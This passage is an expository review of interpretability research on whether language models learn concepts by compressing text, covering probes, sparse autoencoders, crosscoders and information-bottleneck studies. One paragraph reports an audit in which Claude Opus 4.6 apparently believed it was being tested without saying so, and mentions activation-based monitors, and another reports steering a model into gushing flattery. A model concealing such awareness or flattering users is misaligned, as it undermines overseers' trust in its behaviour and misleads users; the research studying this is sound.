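Vafa and colleagues also applied their method to Othello. They gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, trained networks on a few examples, and repeated this with new labels. If a network generalizes by board, it should predict the same label for two games that lead to the same board, and often different labels for games that lead to different boards. They scored networks on each of these, with a maximum of 1. The transformer trained on Othello games scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike, about the same as an untrained one (0.71). It scored 0.62 for distinguishing different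 boards, below the untrained network's 0.84.

This is compatible with the finding that a linear probe reads 99.6% of squares correctly, because the tests measure different things. The probes were trained on a large number of games to read each square, and they could ignore everything else in the activations. In Vafa and colleagues' test, the network had only a few examples and no indication that the board was relevant. It might have generalized from recent moves or the number of legal moves instead.

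Random labels are also an unusual task. A network that represents each square accurately would tend to give the same label to boards that differ in one square, which could lower its second score. But networks with better scores were also better at learning more natural tasks, such as identifying which player has more discs. The scores seem to measure something useful, even if a low score doesn't show that a network fails to represent the board.

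Vafa and colleagues trained networks to write out the board. Even when a network got the board wrong, its version often allowed exactly the same next moves as the true board. The networks also tended to confuse boards that had the same legal moves. We would expect this if training on next moves mainly preserves the distinctions that matter for the next move.

Architecture may matter too. In a simpler task, networks tracked a position that moved along a line of five squares. Every network's top prediction was always legal, but an LSTM scored 0.78 and 0.92 on the two measures, while a transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68. A transformer can recompute the position from earlier moves, so it gains less than an LSTM from organizing its activations around the position.

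### What decides whether a hidden variable appears

In the positive cases, the variable affected the predictions the network had to make. Beliefs about the hidden state determine which letters are likely, and the board determines which moves are legal. The force also determines a planet's path, but a network that can see a long stretch of the orbit can get the same predictions from an ellipse. A network may not represent a variable, even one that shaped every training example, if another description predicts equally well or better.

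The successful probes also targeted a variable in the form the network used. Othello-GPT seemed to lack a linear representation of the board until researchers probed for the current player's discs instead of black discs. Similarly, the long-context orbit network gave much weaker results when researchers probed for force than when they probed for ellipses. A negative probing result may therefore reflect the researchers' choice of concept.

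Some tests are also harder to pass than others. Researchers could read the board state from Othello-GPT's activations, and the network used it, but similar networks did poorly at applying the board state to an unfamiliar task after only a few examples.

Loss alone doesn't distinguish the positive cases from the negative ones. The orbit network predicted extremely well and the lookup table perfectly, while Jerpelea's network represented its latent variable only partly, though better than guessing. Sentiment is more like the board than the force in one respect, because a network can't predict a review's words as well without some substitute for the opinion. A count of favorable phrases might be enough, however. Researchers could check this with Jerpelea's method. They would steer a model along a sentiment direction as it writes, keep only the texts whose word counts suggest the wrong opinion,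 and test whether a new network's readout follows the planted opinion or the words.

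## Features found without labels

A probe can find only a concept that researchers have thought of and labeled. Linear probes seemed to miss the Othello board until Nanda and colleagues relabeled the discs. Nobody has a list of everything a language model might track. If the compression argument is right, a network will track whatever helps it predict text, which may include things nobody would think to label.

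Researchers therefore also break activations down into features without labels and work out afterwards what each feature responds to. Their main tool, the sparse autoencoder, is based on the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap.

### More features than dimensions

A layer with 4,096 activations has room for at most 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, but text has many more properties than that. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, proposed that networks fit in extra features by giving them directions that are only roughly at right angles. They called this superposition. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) explains that the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Superposition causes interference, because the readout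 for one feature picks up a little of every other active feature, but the interference stays small if only a few features are active at a time.

Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then restore the list. The loss weighted each feature's squared error by that feature's importance. The networks tended to keep features that were important and rarely active together.

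An example with one unit and two features shows why. Suppose a text can contain praise, a complaint about delivery, both or neither. Each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. As in the toy networks, the unit uses the same weight to store a feature and to read it back, and a negative readout counts as 0. The network could use the unit for praise alone and always output the average value for delivery complaints. Or it could store praise as 1 and a delivery complaint as −1. This works perfectly unless a text contains both, in which case they cancel out and the network detects neither.

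The table gives the total loss over 1,000 texts. Praise always has an importance of 1.

| Texts with each feature | Texts with both | Importance of delivery | Loss if the unit stores only praise | Loss if it stores both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 90 | 20 |
| 500 | 250 | 1 | 250 | 500 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.05 | 4.5 | 10.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.05 | 4.5 | 0 |

Sharing the unit works better when both features are rare. If each occurs in half of the texts, they appear together too often, and the network should drop one. It should also drop delivery if delivery matters little, unless the two features never appear together, because then storing both adds no error.

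This is the closest we have to a mechanism linking limited space to features. But the limited space here is the number of activations, so the compression is lossy. The compressed length of the text matters only in determining how important a feature is. A feature is important to a language model if losing it would increase the number of bits needed to encode the text.

The calculation may also explain why sentiment was so easy to find in the 2017 Amazon review model. Nearly every review expresses an opinion, so sentiment would constantly interfere with any feature that shared its direction. If sentiment is important enough to keep, the model should give it a direction of its own. Nobody has tested this idea on that model, and it wouldn't explain why the direction lined up with a single unit.

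### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a layer's activations are sums of a few features from a large set, a second network, called an autoencoder, might be able to recover the set. Suppose a layer has two units, with activations of 1.9 and 0.1 on some text, and the autoencoder has three features with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87).

1. The encoder computes a weighted sum of the activations for each feature. If the weights match the directions, the results are 1.9, −0.86 and −1.04. (Real encoders also add a constant to each.)
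2. The autoencoder sets negative results to zero, which leaves 1.9, 0 and 0. Some versions instead keep a fixed number of the largest results.
3. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's value and adds the products. The reconstruction is (1.9, 0).
4. The loss penalizes both inaccurate reconstructions and active features.

A common form of the loss is

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (z₁ + z₂ + … )

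where x is the list of activations, x̂ is the reconstruction, the z's are the feature values, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0.1, the example has a loss of 0.01 + 0.19 = 0.20. Values of about 1.96 for the first feature and 0.12 for the second would reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the penalty alone would then be 0.207. The autoencoder therefore does better with one active feature and a small error.

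Training repeats this on millions of lists of activations and adjusts the weights and directions to lower the loss. Halving every feature value and doubling the length of every direction would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. To keep training from lowering the loss this way, developers can fix the lengths or include them in the penalty.

The result is a numbered list of features without names. To name one, researchers usually collect the passages on which it is most active and ask a language model to describe what they have in common. One way to test the description is to give a language model passages with some words marked and have it judge, using the description, whether the feature was active on those words. This process reintroduces human concepts, so a feature that is hard to describe will score badly even if the network relies on it.

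### What the features look like

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and another responded to over-the-top praise. When the researchers raised the praise feature to several times its normal maximum, the model lavishly praised a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses".

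An unsupervised method found a feature for gushing flattery, and this feature affected what the model wrote. Gushing flattery is related to sentiment but is a much narrower concept than favorable opinion. This narrowness fits the suggestion from the ablation studies that a probe's sentiment direction may be the main component of several more specific directions. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, found another specific feature in Pythia-6.9B, which was active in text from critics' reviews.

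We shouldn't read these lists as inventories of a model's concepts. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) notes that autoencoders trained with different random seeds learn partly different features. Autoencoders may also distort hierarchies of concepts, such as anger and fear as kinds of unpleasant emotion. In tests on artificial hierarchies, *From Flat to Hierarchical* found that existing autoencoders didn't capture the structure faithfully. Its own version preserved the hierarchy better. It picks the feature that best matches the activations, subtracts that feature's contribution, and repeats this on what is left.

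The features also leave out part of what the model uses. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimates that replacing the real activations at one layer with a good autoencoder's reconstructions usually makes the model's predictions as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Researchers often report a more favorable number, which compares this damage with the damage from setting all the activations to zero. Suppose the loss is normally 2, rises to 2.4 with the reconstructions, and rises to 10 with zeros. The autoencoder has then "recovered" 95% of the loss, but an increase of 0.4 can still mean losing much of what the model learned in training.

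### Interpretable features in random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether a clear description of a feature shows that the network learned it. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of the same models with random weights. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many features as the layer had activations, and used 32 features at a time. A language model then described 100 randomly chosen features from each autoencoder and took the marked-words test.

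The scores for trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model but were more clearly separated in small models. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced each word's usual vector in the trained model with random noise, using new noise every time the word appeared. The scores fell almost to chance, so high scores aren't automatic, but the test doesn't detect whether the network has been trained.

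Much of the structure probably comes from language itself. Words like "serendipitous" appear rarely, so text is already a sparse combination of many possible items. Multiplying by a random matrix changes the words' directions, but the activations are still sums of a few directions. An autoencoder can recover these directions, and a description like "active on the word *serendipitous*" is easy to verify. In simulations, random networks sometimes made their inputs look sparser. Because structure from the text can appear without training, probes also need untrained networks as a baseline.

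Heap and colleagues also found a difference between trained and random networks when they measured how many different tokens activated each feature. Most features in random networks responded to one or a few tokens at every layer, while features in trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as we would expect if they tracked something more abstract than a word. The measure is crude, since a feature could also respond to many unrelated tokens. Still, knowing that a sentiment feature responds to unfamiliar ways of expressing approval is much more informative than knowing that it has a high interpretability score.

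### Do the features make better probes?

Radford and colleagues needed only a handful of labeled sentences to train a good sentiment classifier. A good dictionary of features might make other concepts as easy to classify. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a tweet expresses happiness or whether a headline appeared on the front page.

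They ran each text through Gemma-2-9B and put the last token's activations through an autoencoder. Then they selected the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. For comparison, they trained five kinds of ordinary probe on the original activations. They then picked the method that did best on a validation set, as a practitioner would, and compared results on new texts with and without autoencoder probes among the options.

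With plenty of balanced data, a practitioner would have picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance would have fallen slightly. The autoencoder probes didn't help on average when examples were scarce or one class was rare, and they did no better than an ordinary probe when some labels were wrong. On eight tasks where the test texts had been altered, for example translated into another language, they often did worse than ordinary logistic regression.

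One reply is that classification is the wrong test for autoencoders, which are supposed to help people discover concepts they didn't already have in mind. Each of these tasks started with a chosen concept. An ordinary probe also has an advantage because it can use everything in the activations, including whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. This reply has some merit, and the named features sometimes revealed problems. In a probe for the phrase "living room", one of the eight features responded to scientific equipment. On the altered texts, keeping only the feature for living rooms added 0.024 to the probe's chance of ranking a positive example above a negative one.

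Kantamneni and colleagues also tried uses closer to discovery, such as detecting misleading correlations and badly labeled datasets. Autoencoders looked promising at first, but simple methods without them gave similar results. They don't rule out other uses, and they cite studies in which autoencoder features helped remove bias from a classifier and find unwanted features in a model of human preferences. Each study examines a single case, and the rigor of their comparisons varies.

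Labels for sentiment are plentiful, so researchers have little reason to prefer an autoencoder to a probe. An autoencoder is mainly useful here for suggesting distinctions, such as flattery versus approval, that researchers can then test by other means.

### Following features through training

If compression produces concepts, features should appear as the loss falls. Ge and colleagues studied when features appear in two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion weights. They used 32 snapshots of each, from its random starting weights to the end of training at step 143,000.

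Separate autoencoders for each snapshot would have numbered their features differently, so the researchers trained one crosscoder, an autoencoder that reconstructs the activations of all the snapshots from a single shared list of feature values. Each feature has a separate direction for every snapshot. If a feature doesn't exist yet in an early snapshot, the penalty shrinks its direction there almost to zero, so the length of the direction shows how strong the feature is at each point in training.

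Some features were present in the random network, as Heap and colleagues' results would suggest, and gradually faded. Most of the others started to form around step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training and after the loss had fallen steeply. Ge and colleagues compared the model's predictions with the actual frequencies of single tokens and pairs of tokens, and found that the early improvement came almost entirely from learning those frequencies.

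We would expect this order from the diluted two-word reviews, since learning common words reduces the loss much more than learning sentiment does. Once the network has learned the easy patterns, it can reduce the loss further only by learning subtler ones.

More complex features also tended to appear later. Features that respond to the preceding token arose around steps 1,000 to 5,000, while those that depend on a wider context mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. But for 100 randomly chosen features, the correlation between complexity, as rated by a language model, and the time of peak strength was only 0.31. A separate study, *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), found that some features changed from detecting particular tokens to detecting grammatical categories, even after the model's accuracy on the task levelled off.

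To test whether the features matter, Ge and colleagues used sentences like "The teachers near the desk are", in which the verb has to agree with a noun several words back. Removing a few dozen features from the smaller model ruined its performance, and keeping only a few dozen mostly preserved it. Features for plural nouns appeared before those that respond to the end of a phrase like "near the desk". Ge and colleagues didn't run a similar test on sentiment.

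Ge and colleagues also measured how tightly the features are packed, using a formula from Elhage and colleagues. A feature's dimensionality is the squared length of its direction, divided by the sum of the squared overlaps between that direction and every feature's direction, including its own. A feature that overlaps with no other has a dimensionality of 1. Praise and delivery complaints, stored as 1 and −1 on one unit, each have a dimensionality of 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. In the smaller model, the features' total dimensionality first fell and then rose around the time most features emerged, eventually reaching about 70% of the available dimensions. Ge and colleagues think the network packed its initial features more tightly to make room for new ones.

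These results support the compression argument better than a single trained model could, because the features appear when further reductions in loss depend on them. The results can't show that lower loss caused the features, because the number of weight updates rose as the loss fell. A crosscoder also finds only features that fit its assumptions, so it could have missed a concept that formed earlier but was spread across many directions.

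### What happens when space runs out

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition. One famous example, which he had helped to find, was an image network that seemed to store a car feature among unrelated dog neurons. He now says that no later part of the network uses that combination of neurons.

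He proposes that a network with little room merges related concepts instead of packing unrelated ones together. For example, a small image network has one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one has separate neurons for specific cars. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Many apparent exceptions make sense given how the neuron developed. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

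The two accounts differ on how a small network would represent sentiment. If Cammarata is right, it should have a general unit for approval, which splits into units for particular kinds of praise in larger networks. Under superposition, a small network might store approval together with an unrelated concept that rarely occurs in the same text. Researchers could test these predictions by training networks of different sizes on the same reviews.

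Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis, and his percentages depend on how strong an activation must be to count and on what qualifies as one job. He studied units inside the layers, while Heap and colleagues studied the activations passed from one layer to the next, so both sets of results could be correct. A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also reports that neurons are sparse and that short descriptions can capture what they do.

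Other researchers still take superposition as their starting point. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) point out in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that even a perfect list of features wouldn't make a network easy to understand. The connections between features also have to pass through a limited number of dimensions, so two features that never occur together can appear strongly connected.

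### Translating activations into text

A newer method describes activations in ordinary language instead of as a list of features, so researchers don't have to choose a concept in advance or name thousands of features afterwards. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses two copies of a language model. One turns a list of activations into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Reinforcement learning trains both to make the reconstruction accurate, so the description has to carry information about the activations.

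The training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being true or understandable. The copy of the language model that writes them is already good at producing plausible text, so a fluent description is weak evidence that the activations contain what it mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training and often included user traits, such as occupation, that the model could infer from context. When they used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions suggested that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so, and they checked such findings with independent methods. A description of a reviewer as disappointed would need the same kind of check, such as an intervention on the corresponding activations.

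In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic on December 3, 2026, in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but this has proved difficult. It now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Translating activations into text is proving more tractable, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, though Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defense.

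## Comparisons across models and with human categories

If compressing text produces concepts, models that compress text better should usually represent concepts better. Researchers have compared models' compression performance with their test scores, the accuracy of probes, and how closely their groupings of words match people's. Some of these studies measure lossless compression of text, while others measure the loss of detail inside the network, and the two kinds of study give different results.

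### Fewer bits and higher scores

In the best-known comparison, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured how many bits per character 31 public models needed to compress recent web pages, Python code and mathematics papers. They compared these figures with the models' average scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematical reasoning. The correlation was −0.93 overall and about −0.95 within each area, where −1 would mean that scores rose in a perfectly straight line as the number of bits fell.

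The correlation between benchmark scores and compression was much weaker when the text did not match the skill being tested, as when mathematics scores were compared with compression of web pages, or knowledge scores with compression of code. The mathematics comparison excluded Alibaba's Qwen models, which gave suspiciously high probabilities to the benchmark questions and had probably seen some of them in training.

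Huang and colleagues didn't look inside any of the models, so their result is only indirect evidence about learned concepts. Some of the benchmarks are also tests of prediction themselves. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, they counted the option the model gave the highest probability as its answer, so it isn't surprising that better predictors did better.

The linear relationship hasn't held up well for newer models. Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, repeated the coding comparison with more recent models and found no clear correlation. They suspected that the tests were partly measuring whether a model used the expected answer format, so they gave every model the same short extra training on 4,995 examples and tested it on more programming languages and task types. The correlation returned, at −0.956, but it was with the logarithm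 of the score, so saving a tenth of a bit adds more points for a model that already compresses well. The fit was worse for single tasks and for the database language SQL.

### Better prediction and better probes

*Generative Pretraining from Pixels* (Chen, Radford and colleagues, 2020), the image experiment that Sutskever used as evidence, examined representations with linear probes. Three of its transformers learned from the same images, and the probes became more accurate as each model's pixel predictions improved. The table gives probe accuracy at the best layer on ImageNet, a set of photographs sorted into categories.

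| Weights | Activations per position in each layer | Probe accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 76 million | 512 | 41.9 |
| 455 million | 1,024 | 54.5 |
| 1.4 billion | 1,536 | 60.3 |

But at the same loss, probes worked better on larger models than on smaller ones, so loss alone didn't determine how readable the categories were. Part of the advantage may come from giving the probe more activations, as with the wider LSTMs. In 2024, El-Nouby, Klein and colleagues at Apple found a similar trend in image models with up to 7 billion weights. Average probe accuracy on 15 tests rose as the loss fell, although these probes were more flexible than linear ones.

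The best-controlled comparison for sentiment is in *PolyPythias*, by van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025). They studied Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. They used ten training runs for each size, all on the same text but with different random starting weights and document orders. They trained probes for seven properties, including sentiment in SST, and compared the probes' code lengths with those for untrained networks.

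Probes did better on larger models, both for grammar and for sentiment. For properties related to meaning, such as sentiment, code lengths measured relative to an untrained network were 5 to 10 percentage points lower in models with more than 100 million weights than in smaller ones. Every size was trained on the same text, so the data can't explain the difference, and with ten runs per size, it is unlikely to be luck. But the probe again had more activations to use in the larger models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of compression.

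Probe scores began to rise around step 1,000 and mostly levelled off around step 10,000, 7% of the way through training. Ge and colleagues found that, in other Pythia training runs, most features that depend on a wide context appeared after that point. A probe can therefore reach most of its final accuracy on sentiment before most of those features exist, perhaps by relying on words and short phrases.

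Later training may still make sentiment easier to find. *Optimal Representation Size* (2026) fitted sentiment probes to Pythia snapshots after reducing the activations to the few directions along which they varied most. When labeled examples were scarce, probes on later snapshots benefited from keeping fewer directions. This may be because training moves more of the useful information into the main directions, where a probe needs fewer labels to find it.

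### The information bottleneck

Conklin and colleagues tested whether models discard information they don't need, and whether the models that do this best also score best. They used the information bottleneck, a theory that Tishby and colleagues proposed in 2000. It treats a good internal state as one that minimizes

I(X; Z) − β × I(Y; Z)

where X is the input, Z is the network's internal state and Y is the text to come. I(X; Z) is the mutual information between the input and the state, and I(Y; Z) is the mutual information between the state and the text to come. The number β sets how many bits about the input it is worth keeping to gain one bit about what follows.

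In the example of the two-word reviews with fixed opinions, a network has read two words and has to predict the third. The table compares four things its state could keep, with information measured in bits. Lower values of the objective are better.

| What the state keeps | About the first two words | About the next word | Objective, β = 10 | Objective, β = 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both words in order | 1.904 | 0.145 | 0.46 | −0.99 |
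| The number of "good"s | 1.584 | 0.145 | 0.14 | −1.31 |
| Whether both were "good" | 0.925 | 0.108 | −0.16 | −1.24 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Forgetting the order saves 0.32 bits without making predictions worse, so the first option is never best. When β is 20, the best state counts the "good"s, which is equivalent to tracking the log-odds that the writer is pleased. When β is 10, the full count no longer improves predictions enough to justify the extra bits, and a cruder distinction is best.

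### Estimating information in thousands of dimensions

Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for a large model. Conklin and colleagues estimated them with a method called soft entropy:

1. Scale each list of activations to length 1, so that only its direction matters.
2. Compare it with 100 random directions and divide it among them in shares that add up to 1, giving larger shares to closer directions.
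3. Average the shares over many positions in the text and calculate the entropy of the result, which is high if the shares are spread evenly.
4. Repeat this using only the positions where a particular token occurs. The average drop in entropy is the estimated information about the token.

Suppose there are only two random directions and two equally common words. If the shares are 0.9 and 0.1 for "good" and 0.1 and 0.9 for "bad", they average 0.5 and 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. The entropy for each word separately is 0.47 bits, so the state has an estimated 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of information about the word.

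One hundred directions are few for a layer with thousands of activations, but halving the number changed the estimates without changing the overall pattern. Conklin and colleagues present the estimates as a way to compare models on the same text, not as the true amounts. Still, a sentiment direction often accounts for only a small part of the activations, so it might barely affect the estimates.

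Conklin and colleagues summarize each model with a ratio, the information about the text to come divided by the information about the input, and call a model optimally compressed if this ratio is 1. But the ratio can be low even when nothing is wasted. In the two-word example, counting the "good"s keeps everything useful and as little else as possible, but its ratio is 0.145/1.584, or about 0.09. They acknowledge that the true limit can be stricter than the simple one they use. A higher ratio may therefore mean that a model is more efficient, but a ratio near 1 isn't always achievable.

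### Two phases, with exceptions

OLMo2 7B first gained information about the text to come, then lost information about the input. The 32-billion-weight version went through the same two phases. The 1-billion-weight version completed only the first, then fluctuated and drifted slowly away from the limit. Conklin and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain size to compress data of a given complexity.

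Size isn't the only factor, though. Pythia-1.4B went through both phases, while Pythia-6.9B was still gaining information late in training. Conklin and colleagues think the larger Pythia was undertrained, since it was trained on only 7.5% as much text as the smallest OLMo2. Ge and colleagues found many features forming in Pythia-6.9B, so a model can learn concepts without first losing information about the input.

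Most of the information that Conklin and colleagues measured concerned the last four tokens or fewer, and they couldn't break down the rest. When they described the text by runs of three or four tokens, the later phase reduced information about both the input and the text to come. The models therefore lost some useful information, although the ratio improved. Conklin and colleagues suggest that this happens because earlier and later text are so similar that it is hard to compress one without the other.

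### What correlated with scores in 47 models

Conklin and colleagues then compared 47 open models from six families. The table shows how several measures correlated with the models' average scores on six benchmarks, which cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and following instructions. The first three measures describe text by single tokens.

| Measure | Correlation with average score |
| --- | --- |
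| Information about the input | −0.38 |
| Information about the text to come | 0.08 |
| Ratio of the second to the first | 0.52 |
| Information about people's preferences | 0.76 |

Models with a higher ratio scored better, and so did models that devoted more of their state to the surrounding context and less to the current token. Models with more information about the text to come did not score noticeably better. These results fit the idea that good models drop superficial detail. But the ratio isn't a measure of lossless compression, so the results don't show that models with a lower loss scored better.

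The researchers measured preference information using pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which raters had preferred. They estimated how much information a model's state contained about which response that was. The preferred responses were often also more correct or relevant, so a model that can recognize good answers should do well on both this measure and the benchmarks.

The strongest correlation, which involves preference information, is the least relevant to the compression argument because preference information comes partly from post-training. Post-training consistently raised it in Llama models and Gemma 3, but not in earlier Gemma models. On the instruction-following benchmark, scores had a correlation of 0.39 with preference information and almost no correlation with the ratio (0.07).

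### Older objections to the bottleneck theory

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported the two phases in 2017, in small networks that classified handwritten digits. Conklin and colleagues describe two objections from 2019. Saxe and colleagues showed that the apparent loss of information can come from a network's nonlinearity, the function each unit applies to its total input. Goldfeld and colleagues found that networks don't have to compress to generalize.

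Some nonlinearities flatten out, so all large inputs produce nearly the same activation. If researchers sort activations into bins, these inputs land in the same bin and the network seems to have lost information. This effect is a less likely explanation for the OLMo2 results. The soft entropy estimate uses the direction of the whole state instead of binning each unit, and the 1-billion-weight model did not compress although it belongs to the same family as the two that did. But Conklin and colleagues haven't ruled it out, because they didn't train otherwise identical models with different nonlinearities.

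A broader version of the objection does apply, because two different texts will almost never produce exactly the same activations in a transformer. When the estimated information about the input falls, the states for different tokens have become harder to tell apart using 100 random directions, but a probe might still tell them apart easily. The results are therefore better evidence that training rearranges the activations than that it removes information about the input.

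The objection about generalization also still holds. With a correlation of 0.52, many models could score well without a high ratio, and the smallest OLMo2 model learned to predict text without approaching the limit.

### Do models group things as people do?

A model could represent concepts clearly but group things differently from people. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 models with human judgments from three classic psychology studies of the 1970s. People in those studies judged how well 1,049 items fitted 34 categories, such as birds or furniture. They rated a robin, for example, as a more typical bird than a bat.

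The researchers used k-means to cluster each model's activations for the items. They set the number of clusters to the number of human categories but used no other information about those categories. Then they measured agreement with the human categories on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. All models scored above chance, at around 0.55 at their best layers. BERT-large, with only 340 million weights, reached 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times its size.

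Some of the other figures are inconsistent. Shani and colleagues report average agreement of about 0.45 for the models' input vectors, which represent words without context. But in their detailed results, no listed model reaches 0.3 on any of the three datasets, and many large models are close to zero. The input vectors may therefore match human categories much less well than the reported average suggests.

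Agreement on typicality was weaker. The researchers measured the cosine between the vector for each item, such as "robin", and the vector for its category, such as "bird", and correlated it with people's typicality ratings. The table gives results for the input vectors, by the year of the psychology study.

| Model | 1973 | 1975 | 1978 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word2Vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
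| BERT-large | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Word2Vec, a 2013 method that gives each word one fixed vector, did better than a model with 70 billion weights. Word2Vec would be a very poor text compressor, so compressing text better doesn't guarantee a closer match on this test. The correlations were generally even weaker at the layers that best matched human categories than in the input vectors, which are only the starting point for a large model. BERT-large lost most of its advantage at those layers.

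These weak correlations don't show that the models lack information about typicality. Cosine similarity uses every activation in a fixed way, including those related to spelling, grammar or word frequency, which a probe could learn to ignore. The experiment tests whether typicality dominates the similarity between two words, which is a much stronger requirement than being readable by a linear probe.

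### Are human concepts less compact?

Shani and colleagues also conclude that models compress concepts more aggressively than people do. They score a set of clusters by adding two quantities:

L = complexity + β × distortion

Complexity is the number of bits that an item's cluster reveals about which item it is. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item's activations and the center of its cluster. The score is complexity plus β times distortion, with β set to 1. A lower score means a better balance between having few categories and keeping similar things together. The models' own clusters always scored lower than the human categories.

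A small example shows a problem with this comparison. Suppose a model represents each item by one number: 0 for robin and sparrow, and 2 for penguin and salmon, perhaps because the last two swim. People would group the three birds together and leave the salmon by itself. This grouping has a complexity of 0.81 bits and a distortion of 0.67, so L is 1.48. K-means would put penguin with salmon, which gives a complexity of 1 bit, no distortion and a lower L of 1.

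The distortion of both the k-means groups and the human categories is measured in a model's activations. People didn't form their categories to reduce this distortion, as k-means did, so it would be surprising if the human categories scored as well. To find out whether human concepts are less compact, researchers would need to measure the human categories using people's own judgments of how similar the items are.

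The scale of the activations also affects L. If we halve the numbers in the example, the distortion of the human categories falls to a quarter of its value and their L becomes 0.98, slightly better than that of the k-means groups, even though the model would still represent the same relations among the items.

Shani and colleagues found no significant correlation between L and MMLU scores (r = −0.20). This doesn't necessarily contradict the correlation of 0.52 that Conklin and colleagues found, because L describes how a model clusters a list of nouns, while their ratio describes its states on ordinary web text. Shani and colleagues also used only 13 models for this test, too few for even a correlation of 0.52 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

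### Why BERT did better than larger models

BERT is an encoder, which uses the words on both sides of a position, while Llama and Gemma are decoders, which use only the words before it. Shani and colleagues suggest that understanding and generating language may call for different kinds of representation. To check whether training data explained why encoders agreed better with human categories, they compared a few model families whose data they could roughly match, and the difference remained.

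But encoders and decoders also have different training objectives. BERT's loss on hidden words isn't a compressed length, so we can't say which type of model compresses better. The encoders in the study also included the text half of CLIP, which learned to match captions with pictures. It had the highest typicality correlation of any model on the 1973 data, at 0.53, perhaps because pictures contain information about what a typical bird looks like.

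The image experiments suggest that encoders aren't better in general. When Chen and colleagues trained the same transformer to fill in hidden pixels instead of predicting the next one, its best linear probe was 6 percentage points less accurate on ImageNet. After further training on labeled images, the difference almost disappeared. So which objective looks better depends on the data and on how researchers test the representation.

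Model size had no consistent effect on how well models matched human categories in English. Larger models matched them better in Spanish, German, Italian and Russian, probably because smaller models had seen too little text in those languages. In OLMo-7B, agreement with human categories reached about 80% of its final value in the first fifth of training and improved slowly afterwards. Sentiment probes on Pythia also made most of their improvement early in training.

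### When size, data and training change together

A company that can afford a larger model can usually also afford more text, better filtering and more careful training. Any of these could both lower a model's loss and improve its representations, without either change causing the other.

Suppose one developer's three models compress text to 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78 bits per byte, and a sentiment probe scores 90% on each. Another developer trains its models on more product reviews. They compress the same text to 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 bits per byte, and the probe scores 95% on each. Across all six models, the correlation between bits per byte and probe accuracy is −0.99. Within each family, however, accuracy doesn't change as compression improves, and the extra reviews could explain the whole correlation.

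Models from the same family share data and design, so the 47 models in the study by Conklin and colleagues provide less evidence than 47 independent ones would. The researchers also calculated correlations that adjust for the number of weights, but not for data or training method.

*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo et al., 2025) examined relations such as countries and their capitals. It found that how linearly a model represents a relation is linked to how often the related words occur together in the pretraining data. This link held throughout pretraining, and the model's general ability at the time didn't explain it. If the same is true of sentiment, a model trained on many reviews could represent sentiment more clearly than one that compresses text better but was trained on few reviews.

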